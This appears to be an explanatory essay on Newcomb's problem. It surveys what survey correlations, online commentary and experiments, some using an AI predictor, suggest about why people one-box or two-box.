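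Selection by prior belief should be weaker in decision theory than in philosophy of religion. Many people are religious long before they choose a career, and their faith gives them a motive to study philosophy of religion. Hardly anyone grows up with a view on Newcomb's problem, and most people who have one probably acquired it by studying or reading philosophy. Most specialists in religion also reject the majority view among other philosophers, whereas decision theorists favor the same view as other philosophers by a larger margin. Still, a student's first reaction to Newcomb's problem could affect whether they take another course, so selection may have some effect.

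The surveyors suggest there is perhaps a case for giving specialists' views extra weight when their specialism influenced those views, rather than the reverse. But training can pass on a mistake as easily as an insight, so we would also need some evidence that training in decision theory makes people more reliable.

It is hard to say what such a sign would be, because whether to judge decision theorists by how well their recommended choices turn out is part of the dispute. Preston Greene's "success-first" test favours one-boxing when applied to dispositions to choose, as Spencer notes, so most specialists would fail it. Two-boxers will call that test unfair, as they do the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Neither side can establish the experts' reliability without first taking a position on Newcomb's problem.

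People who have studied the arguments have a further reason to give the majority view less weight. An expert's opinion is useful to an outsider largely because it reflects arguments the outsider hasn't seen. Someone who has already weighed those arguments would count them twice by also giving the experts' verdict its full weight. The majority view still has some value, since people can misjudge an argument they know well, and widespread disagreement from informed colleagues is some evidence that they have.

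Even a reader who trusts the specialists need not take both boxes. Suppose the reader treats the 77% majority as a 77% chance that causal decision theory is correct, gives evidential decision theory the remaining 23%, and weights the dollar gains under each theory by these probabilities. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more under evidential decision theory, while two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under causal decision theory. One-boxing then has the higher weighted value unless the reader is more than 99.9% confident in causal decision theory. The calculation assumes that a dollar of expected value under one theory counts as much as a dollar under the other, which a committed causal decision theorist has no obvious reason to accept.

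## What commentators think drives each camp

Bourget and Chalmers did not ask respondents for their reasons, so commentators have tried to infer them from the correlations and from their own arguments with the other side. Their explanations lead to different predictions, some of which can be tested against the survey data. Experiments on people outside philosophy provide evidence about others.

### God, free will and the predictor

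Much of the guesswork appears in the replies to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* One commenter guessed that theists accept backwards causation more readily than atheists do. Such theists could one-box on causal grounds, since their choice would help cause the earlier prediction. Another suggested that some atheists take both boxes to deny that anything could have godlike powers of prediction. A third attributed the split to determinism, saying that only one-boxers think of themselves as predictable. Someone replied that they considered themselves quite predictable and took both boxes.

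In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) compare the predictor to the God of scholastic debates about whether human freedom is consistent with divine omniscience. They think that if free choices are completely independent of earlier events, Newcomb's problem is either incoherent or needs a supernatural predictor. But they regard the puzzle about rational choice as separate from the theological one.

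If comfort with foreknowledge leads people to one-box, theists should one-box more often than atheists, and in 2009 they did, slightly. If belief in one's own predictability leads people to one-box, libertarians about free will should favour two boxes. The 2009 survey showed no notable link between views on free will and answers to Newcomb's problem. However, theists are often libertarians about free will (r = 0.39 in 2009), so the two influences could partly offset each other, and the published coefficients can't rule this out.

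A bigger problem is that accepting that the predictor is reliable does not settle the choice. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 analysis is a standard defence of two-boxing, held that their argument works even if the predictor is perfect. The evidential calculation favours two-boxing only for someone who thinks the predictor is hardly better than a coin toss, so mild doubts about prediction should not change the choice of anyone who consistently applies either theory.

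Naito and Shirado (2026) ran experiments on Newcomb's problem with real money in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. One box held a guaranteed $1. The other held $3 if an AI system had supposedly predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it had predicted two-boxing. Participants' choices were not associated with their beliefs about free will and determinism. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, averaging about 62%.

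That average is too low to justify one-boxing even on evidential grounds. If p is the chance that the AI is right, one-boxing has the higher expected value only when

3p > 1 + 3(1 − p)

which requires p to be above two-thirds. Yet more than 40% of participants took one box. The result on free will is less decisive, because a sample of about 300 people would miss a correlation of 0.1 more often than not, and the links among philosophers are about that weak.

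### Training and familiarity

The LessWrong post also reports that, of 217 philosophy undergraduates who took the 2009 survey, 40 chose one box, 35 chose two and 142 gave "other" answers, including 114 who said they were insufficiently familiar with the issue. Faculty favoured two boxes, but this difference alone doesn't show that learning more philosophy turns one-boxers into two-boxers.

The figures can't show this, because selection alone could produce the difference. Even if nobody ever changed their mind, the faculty split would emerge as long as two-boxing students were about 1.7 times as likely as one-boxing students to end up in faculty posts:

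(40 / 35) ÷ (198 / 292) ≈ 1.7

Only 75 undergraduates took a side, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 2.7. The undergraduates were also volunteers from outside the target population, and the 75 presumably knew the problem already. Nobody knows how the 114 would have answered after studying it.

Familiarity can also be associated with one-boxing. In LessWrong's own 2012 survey, 726 readers chose one box and 78 chose two. According to the post, almost everything on the site about decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Some commenters credited the influence of the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Others suggested that like-minded readers tend to stay, or that one-boxing may simply be right. If reading does change people's minds, which arguments they read may matter as much as how many they read.

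One commentator argued that philosophers take both boxes because the only well-developed technical theory they know recommends it. A good enough account of "timeless decision theory", which recommends one-boxing because the predictor responds to the agent's way of deciding, might then convert much of the field. This had not happened by 2020, when the split at comparable departments was almost the same as in 2009. But 2020 was early to test the prediction, because Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares published a defence of a related view, functional decision theory, in the *Journal of Philosophy* only that year.

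### Misunderstanding the problem

Some two-boxers may hope to outwit the predictor. One commenter on the LessWrong post describes people who refuse to accept that anyone could predict them accurately. Another admitted that they might try to hide their intention to take both boxes if they faced a real predictor.

Some survey respondents may have thought like this, since the question did not describe the predictor. But misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of two-boxing, because decision theorists, who know the problem best, two-box more than other philosophers.

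The leading defenders of two-boxing do not expect to beat the predictor. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, James Joyce, a prominent causal decision theorist, accepts that it would be better to be the type of person who one-boxes, but thinks this gives no reason to one-box when facing the decision.

One-boxers may be changing the problem too. Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that anyone facing it should give at least some small credence to the idea that their choice affects the boxes. Call that credence c, and suppose that if the influence is real, the choice completely controls what is in the opaque box. One-boxing then gains $999,000 with probability c and loses $1,000 otherwise, so causal decision theory recommends it when

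c × 999,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

or c > 0.001. A doubt of just over one in a thousand is enough. Ninan also observes that the pull of one-boxing disappears in medical cases with the same structure, such as Nozick's example of the fatal gene. He takes this as a sign that the original intuition is not really evidential.

One-boxers are sometimes simply confused too. Some of Naito and Shirado's participants explained that they expected the AI to predict they would make the cautious choice and take both boxes, so they did the opposite and took one. If the AI had made that prediction, they would have earned nothing.

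### Different standards of rational choice

Perhaps both camps understand the case and disagree about what makes a choice rational. David Lewis wrote in 1981 that two-boxers are "convinced by counterfactual conditionals": if he took only one box, he would be a thousand dollars poorer than if he took both. Viger and colleagues quote this remark and Joyce's verdict that the one-boxer "made an irrational choice that cost her $1,000".

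Joyce distinguishes an act's "auspiciousness", or its value as news, from its "efficacy" in bringing about good results. He thinks people feel torn over Newcomb's problem because the two pull in opposite directions. He says "efficacy should always win out in this tug-of-war" when people decide how to act.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, saw no real difference between preferring an act as news and preferring it as something to do, because the agent "makes the news". Leslie (1991) imagines a double in another half of the universe who must do whatever he does, so that if he throws a stone, the double throws one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done".

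Viger and colleagues reject Lewis's conditional. In their view, a one-boxer who had chosen both boxes would not have found the million, because her psychology shapes both her choice and the prediction. They compare the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through cannot affect a ball already in flight, but a golfer who plans to skip it will hit the ball badly.

A two-boxer can reply that the fatal gene also influences both a person's choice of career and their prospects, yet gives them no reason to avoid graduate school. Viger and colleagues' best answer is that the common cause in Newcomb's problem includes the agent's own reasoning, whereas the gene only creates an inclination. Much of the disagreement between the camps is about whether that difference matters.

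Not all philosophers think causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, though. Wolfgang Spohn called his 2012 paper "Reversing 30 years of discussion: why causal decision theorists should one-box".

This explanation fits the specialists better than misunderstanding does, because decision theorists know all the arguments and still disagree. But it comes close to restating the dispute, because it does not explain why someone adopts one standard over the other. The surveys offer little help, since no other philosophical view is strongly linked to Newcomb answers.

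A two-boxer who draws Joyce's distinction should choose both boxes but prefer to learn that they had taken only one, since that would mean they were probably rich. In two experiments, *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* asked people to imagine waking up unable to remember their choice. Only 11 of the 76 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had one-boxed. Most two-boxers outside philosophy don't seem to reason as Joyce does, although some may have taken the question to be about which choice they would stand by.

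The same experiments tested for a link between people's choices in Newcomb's problem and future bias, the preference for having good experiences in the future and bad ones in the past. In the second experiment, 38% of two-boxers and 42% of one-boxers showed the bias, although two-boxers might be expected to show it more because they disregard what has already happened when they choose.

### Philosophical style and temperament

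In the 2020 survey, one-boxing was relatively common among virtue ethicists, communitarians and philosophers who respond to scepticism pragmatically. These groups may be less drawn to formal philosophy, and so less persuaded by the dominance argument for two-boxing.

Yaden and Anderson's *The psychology of philosophy* provides some indirect support. They gave 314 professional philosophers the 2009 survey questions along with measures of personality, reasoning, well-being and life experience. Interest in numerical information was lower among virtue ethicists (r = −0.25), scientific anti-realists (−0.24) and communitarians (−0.19). It was higher among scientific realists (0.23) and physicalists (0.20), who leaned towards two boxes in 2009.

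In Yaden and Anderson's sample, 29.9% chose two boxes and 27.1% chose one. Neither answer is among the views that correlated with numerical interest, personality, performance on a reasoning test or identification with the analytic tradition after they corrected for the number of comparisons. With 314 people, their strict correction would exclude any correlation weaker than about 0.19, so a small link could still exist. If numerical interest were related to one-boxing only through virtue ethics, the expected correlation would be about −0.25 × 0.11, or −0.03, which is far too weak for this study to detect.

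Other evidence counts against the idea that a taste for formal methods favours two-boxing. Logicians split much like other respondents, and philosophers who identify with Quine, himself a logician, leaned towards one box. The evidential argument for one-boxing is also a calculation.

A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed a different trait, pride in being rational. The commenter suggested that two-boxing appeals to people who have this pride, and that atheists and philosophers have more of it than most. Neither the PhilPapers surveys nor Yaden and Anderson measured that pride.

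### How people outside philosophy choose

People without philosophical training do not consistently prefer one-boxing. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three older sets of responses, including those from Shafir and Tversky's experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), and adds two new experiments. The table shows these results with those from Naito and Shirado's second study.

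| Study | People | One-boxed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | Volunteers who had read an argument for each side |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89% | Participants may have thought their choice affected the prediction |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% | A computer program made the prediction |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, first experiment | 99 | 85% | No account of how the predictor worked |
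| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, second experiment | 92 | 34% | The predictor used information gathered beforehand |
| Naito and Shirado, AI conditions | 301 | 42–45% | Real payoffs of up to $4 |

Shafir and Tversky wanted to rule out backwards causation, so they told participants that a program predicted their choices from an existing database. One box held 20 points and the other held 250 or nothing. Most participants still took one box, so Shafir and Tversky proposed that people engage in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if their choice could influence a settled outcome without believing that it can. This diagnosis assumes that one-boxing makes no sense without such influence. An evidential decision theorist would reject that assumption and can one-box without magical thinking.

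*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that the experiment did not present a true Newcomb problem. The program's stated accuracy was 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers, and only about a dollar was at stake. The unequal accuracy doesn't change what evidential or causal decision theory recommends. On the evidential calculation, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.92 × 250 = 230 points, and two-boxing has 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5. On the causal calculation, two-boxing yields 20 points more whatever the box contains. The small stakes are a more serious problem, because participants may have cared about something other than the money.

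In the two newer experiments, a game-show host offers the participant $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without an error has already put $1 million in the participant's bank account if it predicted that the participant would refuse. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing.

The second experiment added a sentence about how the machine gathered its information. Its comprehension questions also covered what happens when the machine is wrong, while those in the first experiment covered only correct predictions. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and that thinking about wrong predictions breaks this habit.

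If so, training in decision theory might encourage two-boxing because students study all four outcomes. But the experiments also used different recruitment platforms, so it is unclear which change mattered. Each experiment also excluded about 71% of recruits for failing checks or misunderstanding the task.

In Naito and Shirado's control group, a random device filled the box. Neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing in that case, yet 26% of people one-boxed in the first study and 15% in the second. Some one-boxing in such experiments is therefore probably due to confusion or carelessness. With an AI predictor, 41% one-boxed in the first study and 42–45% in the second, so belief in a prediction seems to change how people choose.

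When asked how the AI had influenced them, one-boxers often said they had tried to work out what it would predict. Two-boxers more often said they had ignored it, and some mentioned the guaranteed dollar. One-boxers also reported being more willing to take risks. Some participants, then, may have taken both boxes to play safe rather than because of the dominance argument. This motive probably explains little of the two-boxing among philosophers in the PhilPapers surveys, who had no real money to protect.
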